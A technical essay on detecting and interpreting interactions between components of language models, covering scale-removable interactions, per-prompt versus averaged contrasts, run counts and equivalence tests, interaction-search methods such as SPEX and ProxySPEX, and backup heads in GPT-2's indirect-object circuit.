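*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if some strictly increasing change of scale makes the effects additive. Such a change, for example taking logarithms of positive numbers, preserves the order of outcomes and keeps unequal outcomes unequal.

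Whether a change of scale can remove an interaction depends on the signs of the effects. Suppose that adding either component raises the outcome, whether the other is present or absent. A new scale can then replace v(neither) with 0, v(only i) with a positive number a, v(only j) with a positive number b, and v(both) with a + b. If a and b are in the same order as the outcomes they replace, the new scale preserves the order of all four outcomes, and its contrast is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0. A similar assignment works when one or both components consistently lower the outcome.

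For example, the two changes to the ball bearings are perfectly additive on a scale that assigns the four lifetimes, from shortest to longest, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a buyer would have little use for that scale. Loftus holds that response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about a theoretical quantity. That is reasonable for memory research but too strong for engineering, where the lifetime of a bearing or the number of tasks an agent completes may itself be what matters. His objection applies in full when a researcher uses accuracy to infer how two components work inside a model.

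An interaction is non-removable if the effect of at least one component reverses or vanishes when the other component changes. In the notation of the previous section, D_i and G_i then have opposite signs, or exactly one of them is zero. A strictly increasing change of scale preserves those signs, so the difference between D_i and G_i, which is the contrast, cannot become zero.

If D_i and G_i do not share a sign, their difference is at least as large in magnitude as their sum, which is twice the average effect of i. A non-removable contrast is therefore at least twice as large in magnitude as the average effect of one of the components, which gives a quick check. *Buy three but get only two* states a related limit in its subtitle, that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 analysis of variance is always uninterpretable. For MLP1 and MLP2 in the Greater-Than circuit, the contrast of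 −0.216 is smaller in magnitude than the average effect of either layer, so it is removable. It is still informative because there are independent reasons to measure the model's preference in logits, but interpreting it depends on those reasons.

Non-removable interactions may be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as clearly non-removable. Few researchers seem to notice the difference. When they asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, to judge conclusions from three hypothetical experiments, only four recognised the removable interaction as such. The rate of non-removable interactions in ablation studies is unknown because no comparable survey is available.

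### Why an exactly pure interaction keeps its sign

An exactly pure interaction is non-removable in all three senses defined in the previous section. The proof is short because the four outcomes take only two values, x and y, in each case. Let g be any strictly increasing function.

| Kind of purity | Outcomes equal to x | Outcomes equal to y | Contrast | Contrast after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
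| On removal | v(both), v(only i), v(only j) | v(neither) | y − x | g(y) − g(x) |
| On addition | v(only i), v(only j), v(neither) | v(both) | y − x | g(y) − g(x) |
| On average | v(only i), v(only j) | v(both), v(neither) | 2(y − x) | 2[g(y) − g(x)] |

The rows for removal and addition follow directly from the definitions. For purity on average, the two conditions are:

v(both) + v(only i) = v(only j) + v(neither)

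v(both) + v(only j) = v(only i) + v(neither)

Adding these equations gives v(both) = v(neither), and subtracting one from the other gives v(only i) = v(only j). Since g is strictly increasing, g(y) − g(x) has the same sign as y − x, so the contrast keeps its sign in every row. Applying g also keeps equal outcomes equal, so the pair remains pure in the same sense.

For this reason, pure pairs are stronger evidence of interaction than other non-additive pairs. A removable contrast always has a rival explanation, in which the components contribute separately to a hidden quantity and the outcome rises nonlinearly with that quantity. This explanation fails for a pair that is pure on removal. If the outcome rose strictly with the hidden quantity, D_i = 0 and D_j = 0 would mean that neither component contributes anything. Removing both would then change nothing, but for such a pair it changes the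 outcome. The same argument with G_i and G_j covers purity on addition. For purity on average, each component helps in one condition and harms in the other, which a fixed contribution cannot do.

The proof requires exact equality, which experimenters can rarely establish. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" if it depends on one effect being exactly zero, as it does for AND and OR pairs. The interaction in an exclusive-or pair is more secure because its effects have opposite signs, which a small error does not change.

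How much an approximately pure pair shows depends on how close it is to a floor or ceiling. The two systems below have the same contrast in probability, and both are pure on removal with a margin of two percentage points:

| v(both) | v(only i) and v(only j) | v(neither) | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.20 | −0.48 | −2.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.48 | +0.02 |

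In the system that passes 70% of prompts, a scale could remove the interaction only by making the one point between 69% and 70% as large as the 49 points between 20% and 69%. Few experimenters would have a reason to use such a scale. But ordinary log odds stretch the scale in almost exactly this way for the system that passes nearly every prompt, and the two effects become additive. A claim of approximate purity near a ceiling therefore also needs a margin in log odds or another graded measure.

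### Averages over different prompts

Pass-or-fail results depend on the outcome scale because a pass rate is an average over prompts. On one prompt with a fixed answer, the outcome is either 0 or 1, so any strictly increasing rescaling g multiplies the contrast by the positive number g(1) − g(0) and leaves its sign unchanged. Intermediate values such as 0.40 arise only from combining prompts or repeated samples.

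In probability, the contrast of the averages equals the average of the contrasts on individual prompts. Interactions in opposite directions can therefore cancel:

| Prompts | v(both) | v(only i) | v(only j) | v(neither) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half follow AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Half follow OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average is exactly additive, although the components interact on every prompt. You cannot tell from the four rates whether a benchmark is like this or has no interactions, with half the prompts depending only on i and the other half only on j. For example, an agent might need a calculator for arithmetic questions and a search engine for factual ones.

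Averaging can also make a pair look pure when opposite single effects cancel:

| Prompts | v(both) | v(only i) | v(only j) | v(neither) | D_i and D_j | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half follow AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Half follow exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing either component of this pair changes the result on every prompt, breaking half of them and repairing the other half. These changes cancel in the averages, so the pair is pure on removal by that measure, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that either component can replace the other. Rescaling the averages would not expose the mistake, but the researcher could catch it by reporting separately how many prompts each removal broke and how many it repaired.

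Log odds add a further difficulty, because the log odds of an average are not the average of the log odds. Suppose a model samples its answers, so that each prompt has a probability of success, and each component multiplies the odds of success by nine on every prompt:

| Prompts | v(both) | v(only i) and v(only j) | v(neither) | Contrast in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 99.9% | 98.8% | 90% | 0 |
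| Hard half | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Average | 94.9% | 74.4% | 50% | +0.80 |

The components are additive in log odds on every prompt, so the contrast of +0.80 calculated from the average rates comes entirely from mixing easy and hard prompts. To test additivity in log odds, an experimenter should therefore calculate the contrast for each prompt, or for groups of similar difficulty, before averaging. When only overall rates are available, a contrast in log odds describes the benchmark as a whole and may not hold for any prompt in it.

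### What the four rates guarantee

Even without results for individual prompts, the four rates sometimes prove that certain kinds of prompt exist. Write y for the result on one prompt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and consider:

y(both) − y(only i) − y(only j)

This equals 1 if the prompt passes with both components and fails with either one alone. In every other case it is 0 or negative. Averaging over all prompts gives a lower bound:

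share of prompts that need both ≥ v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j)

VanderWeele and Robins (2008) derived the condition behind this bound in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*. If the right-hand side is positive, such cases must exist, whether or not each cause always acts in the same direction. "Need both" here means that neither component is enough alone, so a few of these prompts might also pass with neither component, if each one does harm without the other. Subtracting v(neither) as well gives a bound on strict AND prompts, as in the rotavirus example.

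A bound for backup follows in the same way from:

y(only i) + y(only j) − y(neither) − 1

This equals 1 only if the prompt passes after either removal and fails after both, and otherwise it is 0 or negative. Therefore:

share of prompts that survive either removal but not both ≥ v(only i) + v(only j) − v(neither) − 1

This is VanderWeele and Robins's bound, with removals in place of additions and failures in place of passes. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* makes a related switch for medical treatments by taking the absence of the harmful event as the outcome. Exclusive-or prompts also fit this description. If we count only prompts that also pass in the complete system, the bound becomes v(both) + v(only i) + v(only j) − v(neither) − 2.

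For the 95% system, the bound on backup is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.50 − 1 = 0.10. At least 10% of its prompts survive either removal alone but not both together, and at least 5% are full OR prompts. These figures count prompts, so they do not depend on the outcome scale and hold even though the contrast in log odds is positive. For the 80% system, the bound on prompts that need both is 0 and the bound on backup is negative, so the rates do not show that either kind is present. Both bounds are 0 for the mixture of AND and OR prompts even though half its prompts are of each kind, so a bound of zero is not evidence that such prompts are absent.

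The bounds are stronger if we assume that removing a component never turns a failure into a pass. Only AND and OR prompts then have an interaction, and the contrast in probability equals the share of AND prompts minus the share of OR prompts. At least 20% of prompts for the 80% system would therefore be AND prompts, and at least 15% of prompts for the 95% system would be OR prompts. The assumption is risky for language models because they contain components, such as the negative name movers, that suppress the right answer.

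A prompt can require both components even if the components do not work together. In the two-stage disease, the bound is 0.10% − 0.02% − 0.05% = 0.03%, so some people fall ill only because they have both factors, even though each factor affects only its own stage. Similarly, some of an agent's tasks may require both the search tool and the test runner even though neither tool affects how well the other works.

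The bounds are unnecessary if the experimenter can observe all four outcomes on each prompt. Deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, makes this possible if the software and environment are also reproducible. The experimenter can then count the prompts with each of the 16 possible patterns of passes and failures. These counts distinguish the AND and OR mixture from the benchmark with no interactions, which the averages could not do.

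When answers are sampled, the experiment needs repeated runs. Suppose a prompt has a 50% chance of passing in each of the four configurations, so that neither component matters. One independent run per configuration would still produce the OR pattern one time in 16 by chance. The experimenter has to estimate the four pass probabilities for each prompt, or for groups of similar prompts, before describing any prompt or group as AND or OR.

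## Estimating a contrast and searching for interacting pairs

Each of the four outcomes in a contrast is estimated from a limited number of runs, so each has a sampling error, and all four errors affect the contrast. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the value that unlimited runs would give.

### How many runs a contrast needs

Suppose an experimenter makes m independent runs in each of the four cells, and single runs within a cell vary with standard deviation σ. The mean of a cell then has a variance of σ²/m. The variances of independent estimates add up, whether the estimates enter with a plus or a minus sign. A single-removal effect combines two cells and the contrast combines four, so:

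standard error of a single-removal effect = √2·σ/√m

standard error of the contrast = 2σ/√m

For a pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when p is 50%. At that pass rate, with 100 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.07 for a single-removal effect and 0.10 for the contrast. The contrast's 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 20 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. Reducing the contrast's standard error to 0.02 requires 2,500 runs per cell, or 10,000 in total.

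Interactions are often smaller than single effects, so detecting them takes even more runs. If a contrast is half the size of a single-removal effect, an experimenter needs eight times as many runs per cell to detect it as reliably. The contrast also has twice as many cells, so it needs 16 times as many runs in total.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. With 100 runs per cell and pass rates near 50%, the smallest such contrast is 0.28. The 95% system in the previous section had a contrast of −0.15. Its standard error at 100 runs per cell would be 0.079, so a study of that size would miss the interaction about half the time.

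When the component is a training ingredient, each run is a whole training run, so testing one trained model on more prompts does not reduce the variation between runs. The eight perplexities that Oskin obtained from one design have a standard deviation of about 7, so with one training run per cell, a contrast in perplexity would have a standard error of about 14.

### Reusing and repeating prompts

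The formulas above assume new prompts in every cell. Using the same prompts in all four usually reduces the error, because a hard prompt tends to lower the score in every cell and this effect partly cancels in the contrast. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models by taking the difference in their scores on each question. The same method works here if the contrast is calculated separately on each prompt. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those contrasts divided by √m.

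If the four results on a prompt all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the standard error becomes 2σ√(1 − ρ)/√m. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, so 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.10. (In an example with two models and the same correlation, Miller puts the saving in variance at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Reusing prompts across cells can also increase the standard error. Suppose half the prompts follow an exclusive-or, and the other half pass only with both components or neither. Every cell averages 50%, but the contrast is −2 on the first half and +2 on the second, so 100 shared prompts give a standard error of 0.20. This larger error is the right one for predicting the average contrast on new prompts, because the interaction varies so much between prompts.

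Repeated runs on one prompt share its difficulty, so they are not independent draws from the population of prompts. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and repetition reduces only the part from the answers. In his example, every pass probability from 0 to 1 is equally common across questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions then give a standard error of 0.032 for one cell, but treating them as 1,000 independent runs would give 0.016.

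The error to report depends on the claim. For a claim about only a fixed set of questions, the randomness of the answers is the only source of error, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. For a claim about the model's general behaviour, the reported error must also include the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

Prompts that share a passage or a template are not independent either. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.34, about three times the 0.44 from the usual formula. One remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. For a contrast, each resampled question should include its results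 from all four cells.

### Testing for a negligible effect

In a pair that is pure on removal, both single-removal effects are zero or close enough to zero to ignore. A non-significant test does not establish that an effect is this small. For example, if removing a component lowers the pass rate from 50% to 47%, with 100 runs in each cell, the 95% interval for D_i runs from −0.11 to +0.17. The effect is not significant, but the data are still consistent with a loss of 17 percentage points.

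With enough runs, a statistically significant effect can be mistaken for an important one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter would differ significantly from chance.

An equivalence test addresses both problems by checking whether the effect lies inside a margin, called δ here because m now counts runs. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests the hypothesis that the effect is +δ or more and the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5% level, the experimenter concludes that the effect is within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that the 90% confidence interval must lie inside ±δ.

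For purity on removal, D_i and D_j must both pass this test, and the interval for the contrast must lie entirely outside ±δ. A 95% interval is safer for the contrast if the experimenter did not predict its sign. The claim requires all three results, so there is no need to correct for multiple tests.

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the estimated pass rates are 0.80 with both components, 0.81 with only i, 0.79 with only j and 0.40 with neither. With independent runs, the intervals are:

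| Quantity | Estimate | 100 runs per cell | 1,000 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_i (90% interval) | +0.01 | −0.084 to +0.104 | −0.020 to +0.040 |
| D_j (90% interval) | −0.01 | −0.102 to +0.082 | −0.039 to +0.019 |
| Contrast (95% interval) | −0.40 | −0.566 to −0.234 | −0.453 to −0.347 |

One hundred runs per cell are enough to establish the interaction but not its purity. With 1,000 runs per cell, the pair meets all three conditions. At a pass rate of 80%, the test needs about 1,100 runs per cell to give a component with no effect an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 0.02, it would need about 6,900.

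Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, because the differences it considered important were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

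Another option is to report the smallest margin at which the data would pass the test, which is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. For D_i in the table, this is 0.104 with 100 runs and 0.040 with 1,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports these values but calls them exclusion bounds, because a margin computed from the data shows only which effects the study can rule out. Readers still have to decide whether an effect of 0.104 would matter.

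### Converting between reporting conventions

Studies that fit a regression or use a factorial design often report a multiple of the contrast. The multiple depends on how the analyst codes presence and absence. In a regression, the interaction term is a coefficient β times the product of the two components' codes. If presence is coded as +1 and absence as −1, the product is +1 when both components are present or both are absent, and −1 otherwise. The contrast is then β(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4β, so the coefficient is a quarter of the contrast. If presence is coded as 1 and absence as 0, the product is 1 only when both components are present, and the coefficient equals the contrast.

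Factorial designs traditionally use half the contrast, which is half the difference between the effect of i with j present and its effect with j absent. Halving the contrast also halves its standard error, so significance is unaffected. However, the estimate looks more precise, because its standard error is σ/√m, the same as for the average effect of a single component, instead of 2σ/√m for the full contrast.

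Conventions can differ in the context as well as the multiple. The table shows the result of each convention for the ball bearings, which have only two components, and for checkers A and B on the panel of three. The values are for a full factorial design with the same number of runs in every configuration.

| Reported quantity | Bearings | Checkers A and B | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-system contrast | 80 | −1 | All others present |
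| Half-difference | 40 | 0 | Equal average over all contexts |
| −1/+1 coefficient | 20 | 0 | Equal average over all contexts |
| 0/1 coefficient, all higher-order terms included | 80 | +1 | All others absent |
| 0/1 coefficient, regression stops at pairs | 80 | 0 | Equal average over all contexts |
| 0/1 coefficient with 1 for removed, all higher-order terms included | 80 | −1 | All others present |

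A 0/1 coefficient is a Möbius coefficient of the system only if the regression includes the system's higher-order terms. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove that each coefficient in a regression with 0/1 coding is a Möbius coefficient of the fitted function. If the regression omits a three-way term that the system has, the fitted function differs from the system, and the pair coefficients absorb part of the omitted term.

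The equally weighted average over contexts is called the Banzhaf interaction index, whereas the Shapley interaction index weights contexts unequally. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives the Banzhaf index for a pair as four times the −1/+1 coefficient. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* gives −2 times the coefficient for sets of every size, which is right only for single components.

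### False positives and screening

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 pairs. If no pair interacts, testing every pair at the 5% level will still give about 515 significant contrasts. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a contrast must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. With 100 runs per cell and pass rates near 50%, that is a contrast of about 0.46.

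Holm's method is slightly less strict but also keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, which suits a search whose results will go through further tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either method to every comparison an analyst makes, including those left out of the report.

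The 10,296 estimates are not independent, because they share cells. If sampling error lowers the estimate of v(N without i), it raises all 143 contrasts that involve i, and i can appear to interact with many other components. A full search covers 10,441 configurations: the complete model, 144 single removals and 10,296 joint removals. Extra runs on the first 145 add relatively little compute. Once the errors in those 145 estimates are negligible, only the joint removal contributes to a contrast's standard error, which falls to σ/√m. Each joint-removal cell then needs 625 runs instead of 2,500 for a standard error of 0.02.

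Measuring the single removals first and testing only pairs of heads with large effects reduces the number of tests, since the 20 strongest heads form just 190 pairs. However, this screen discards every pair that is pure on removal, because both single effects are zero.

A first-order search can still be enough for other purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looked for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose joint removal most damaged mathematics. Its method used 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which models interactions and used 500 evaluations across 96 heads. ProxySPEX was limited to three layers and a tenth of the evaluations used in its original study, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well either method finds interacting pairs.

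### Fractional designs and aliasing

Measuring pairs one at a time is inefficient because each run contributes to the contrasts of only a few pairs. In a balanced factorial design, which varies all components at once, every run contributes to every contrast. With R runs, each pair's average contrast has a standard error of 4σ/√R, which is 0.02 when R is 10,000 and σ is 0.5. Measuring pairs one at a time would take about 26 million runs to reach the same precision, with 2,500 runs in each configuration.

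A full factorial design for n components has 2ⁿ configurations, so experimenters with many components run only a chosen fraction. This causes aliasing, which means that two effects produce the same pattern in the configurations tested. Suppose an experiment with three components tests only four of the eight configurations: all present, only A, only B and only C. The system succeeds in the first and fails in the other three. Both the panel of three checkers and a system in which B and C form an AND pair and A does nothing would give this result. In both cases A appears to raise the success rate by 0.5, because the effect of A is aliased with the interaction of B and C.

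Statisticians grade these designs by resolution. At resolution III, single effects can be aliased with pairs, as in this example. At resolution IV, single effects are not aliased with pairs, but pairs can be aliased with each other. Resolution V separates all single effects and pairs from one another, so only interactions among three or more components can distort a pair's estimate. A resolution V design for five components takes 16 configurations instead of 32. For 144 heads it takes at least 10,441, one for each single effect and pair plus one for the overall average.

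These designs also estimate average contrasts in models that lack about half their heads, not full-system contrasts.

### SPEX

A search can use fewer configurations if most interactions are negligible. Kang and colleagues built SPEX on two assumptions. Sparsity means that few of the 2ⁿ coefficients in −1/+1 coding, called Fourier coefficients, are large. Low degree means that the large ones involve only a few components. SPEX aliases coefficients on purpose and then separates them:

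1. Set up eight on/off switches and link each component to a random selection of them. A component is present when an odd number of its switches are on. The 2⁸ = 256 settings of the switches give 256 configurations.
2. Run the model on all of them and compute the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 totals, and every coefficient belongs to exactly one. If the coefficients are sparse, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
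3. Reverse a chosen group of components in every configuration and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its members, so the sign changes over many such groups identify the set it belongs to. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from its total. This may leave another coefficient alone in that total, so repeat until no more can be found.

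Kang and colleagues do this with three independent sets of links, because two coefficients that share a total in one set will probably fall in different totals in another. This takes about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n runs, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 components.

SPEX was tested on parts of prompts: words in film reviews, and sentences or words in two question-answering datasets. The score was the share of variance in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predicted when new random sets of parts were removed. SPEX beat methods without interactions by up to 20%. On one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

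In another test, GPT-4o mini failed 92.1% of the time on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, add that replacing only "trolley" with synonyms had little effect, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the importance of the group as a whole, but it does not confirm a four-way interaction, since replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked as well.

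Other research supports sparsity for prompts. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which sparsity follows. One is that the average output does not drop too quickly as parts of the input are removed. That condition is less plausible for attention heads, because a model may stop working when half of them are removed.

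### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

*ProxySPEX* adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, that if a large set has an important coefficient, its subsets tend to have important coefficients too. The method removes each component with probability one half, records the output, and repeats this for many masks. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Finally, it calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests on film reviews and image captions.

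The fit matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Computing time fell less, to about a third for a small sentiment model and about a fifth for a larger image-and-text model.

The researchers searched for interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about American history. They searched three layers (96 heads) at a time, with 5,000 random masks per group, and used the results to choose which heads to keep in a smaller model. These smaller models answered more test questions correctly than models whose heads were chosen by lasso, a regression method limited here to single effects. With only 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

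Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. After setting some heads in a layer to zero, the experimenters scaled up the rest to compensate, so removing one head changed the output of the others. This scaling may explain part of the increase with depth, but not all of it, because they did the same in early layers, where interactions were weak.

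The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-caption task. For each important coefficient, the researchers calculated the share of subsets with one member fewer that were also important, and the average share was above 80%. A system can score 80% without any important pair terms. The three checkers have five non-zero coefficients: the constant, three single terms and the three-way term. The three-way term scores zero because no pair term is important, but the constant and the single terms count as fully hierarchical by definition, so the average is 4/5 = 80%. Two other measures also support hierarchy. Nearly all the important sets could be built up one member at a time through subsets that were also important. The strictest measure counts only sets whose subsets are all important. It fell somewhat as the researchers included more coefficients, but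 they report that it still strongly favours hierarchy.

Whether a pure pair violates hierarchy depends on the kind of purity. An OR pair is pure on removal but doesn't violate hierarchy here, because the method averages over random masks. Its single and pair coefficients all have magnitude 0.25, and the trees can find either component by its average effect. In an exclusive-or pair, which is pure on average, the single coefficients are zero and the pair coefficient is −0.5. A decision tree normally adds a component only if it immediately improves the tree's predictions. Neither component of an exclusive-or pair does this by itself, so the trees can miss both. *ProxySPEX* reports that the trees performed poorly in simulations where ten sets of five components had effects but none of their subsets did.

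ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, uses the same kind of trees but can also estimate the interactions left in the trees' errors. In principle, this correction recovers an exclusive-or pair that the trees missed. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction adds noise that grows with the number of components, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 components, or when the number of runs is very large.

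A search with random masks can also miss pairs that are pure on removal in the intact model. With 96 heads, a random mask keeps 48 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the intact model is nearly ten standard deviations from the average mask. Calculating full-system contrasts from the fitted coefficients therefore requires extrapolating far beyond the data. Two heads may back each other up in the intact model but show no interaction in models that lack half their heads. Candidates from such a search therefore need the four direct measurements in the full system, on prompts that the search did not use.

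## Interactions measured inside language models

Much of the detailed evidence about interactions inside language models comes from GPT-2 small and a single task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual outcome measure is the name margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The contrast here is D_i + D_j − D_ij, so many of the values below have the opposite sign to the published figures.

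### The circuit and its backup heads

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted by function:

- Three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect that one name occurs twice and pass on its position.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) steer later heads away from that name.
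- Three name movers copy the other name to the output.
- Two negative name movers write against the copied name.
- Eight backup name movers matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing all three name movers together and looking for heads outside the other groups whose direct effect on the margin then exceeded a 2% threshold. They chose eight, a number they described as arbitrary, and only four of those behaved like name movers. The threshold applied to the size of a head's effect after the removal, so a head could qualify even if its effect hadn't changed.

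### Chains among the heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied this circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a normal prompt and an altered one that uses the same template with new names, none of them repeated. To remove a head, they replaced its output on the normal prompt with its output on the altered one, a form of resample ablation.

The four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply them with information form 36 pairs. All 36 contrasts are positive, ranging from +0.004 to +0.503, and no 95% confidence interval includes zero. The largest is between the S-inhibition head L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Removing L5H5 lowers the score by 1.08 when L8H6 is present and by 0.58 when it is absent. A chain would produce this pattern, because removing L8H6 leaves L5H5's information with one fewer route to the output. The smallest contrasts are too small to matter in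 practice, so the evidence for a chain is mostly that all the contrasts are positive.

The S-inhibition heads also form eight pairs with the negative name movers, and these contrasts are all negative, from −0.11 to −0.63. The sign is the same as for backups, but the relationship is different. Removing the negative name mover L10H7 raises the margin by 1.25 in the full model and by 0.62 without L8H6, so its single-removal effect goes from −1.25 to −0.62 and the contrast is −0.63. L10H7 lowers the margin less without L8H6, probably because the name movers then copy the right name less strongly and leave less to suppress.

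The largest contrast in the study, about +2.5, is between the whole circuit and the other 118 heads. Removing the circuit lowers the margin by 4.75, removing the other heads lowers it by 1.44, and removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The contrast exceeds the smaller single loss, which is possible only if some removal improves the outcome. Here, removing the other heads raises the margin by about 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because they favour the wrong name without the circuit, even though they help it when it is present.

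### The eight backups, one at a time

If a head backs up the name movers, removing it should cost more when they are absent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this for each of the eight heads:

| Head | Behaviour described in 2023 | Effect with name movers present | Effect with name movers absent | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Attends to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | −0.260 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | −0.097 |
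| L11H9 | Attends to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | −0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the repeated name, writes negatively | 0.336 | 0.364 | −0.028 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | −0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | +0.015 |
| L11H2 | Writes in favour of the repeated name | −0.359 | +0.237 | −0.596 |

L10H2 behaves most like a backup, since its effect is six times as large without the name movers. L10H6 and L11H9 respond more weakly. Three of the four heads that behave like name movers barely respond, with contrasts of at most 0.02 in either direction. Copying the same name is evidently not enough to make a head compensate for the loss of another.

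L11H2 has the largest of the eight contrasts and accounts for more than half of their sum of −1.06. It is an unusual backup because it lowers the margin in the full model but raises it once the name movers are removed.

### A head's interaction with the rest of the model

Mediation analysts call the contrast between a head and its bypass (the signals that go around it) the mediated interaction. For the name mover L9H9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.294 when the bypass carries the normal prompt and 2.575 when it carries the altered one, so the mediated interaction is −2.281. L9H9 ranks twelfth among the 144 heads by the effect of removing one head, but first by the effect of restoring one head in a run on the altered prompt.

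The mediated interaction doesn't show which other components are responsible. A contrast between two heads switches only those two, while everything else runs on the normal prompt. L10H10 has a mediated interaction of −0.368 but a contrast with the name movers of only +0.015, so there is little sign that it duplicates them. L10H2 has a mediated interaction of −0.074, yet it responds strongly when the name movers are removed. For L9H7, the two measures have opposite signs, +0.181 and −0.028.

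The link to curvature given earlier for this contrast follows from two integrations. Let s move the head's output from its altered value to its normal one as it goes from 0 to 1, and let t do the same for the bypass. If g(s, t) is the outcome, then:

contrast = g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt

The mixed derivative measures how far a small change in the bypass alters the effect of a small change in the head. At each point it equals δ_MᵀHδ_B, where δ_M and δ_B are the full changes in the head and the bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome. This gives an upper limit:

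|contrast| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature between the four configurations)

A large contrast therefore requires a large change to the head, a large change to the bypass and a later computation in which the effect of one change depends on the other. Swapping the two names is a mild change, and the rankings of heads by removal and by restoration then had a correlation of 0.919. With the new, unrepeated names the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. L5H5 has the second-largest removal effect with new names but drops out of the top 26 when the names are swapped. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it leaves much of the computation that detects repetition unchanged.

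Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, which researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these compiled programs and found that in 99 of them every mediated interaction was below 0.00001 in size. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. A method could therefore do well on these models without being able to handle interactions.

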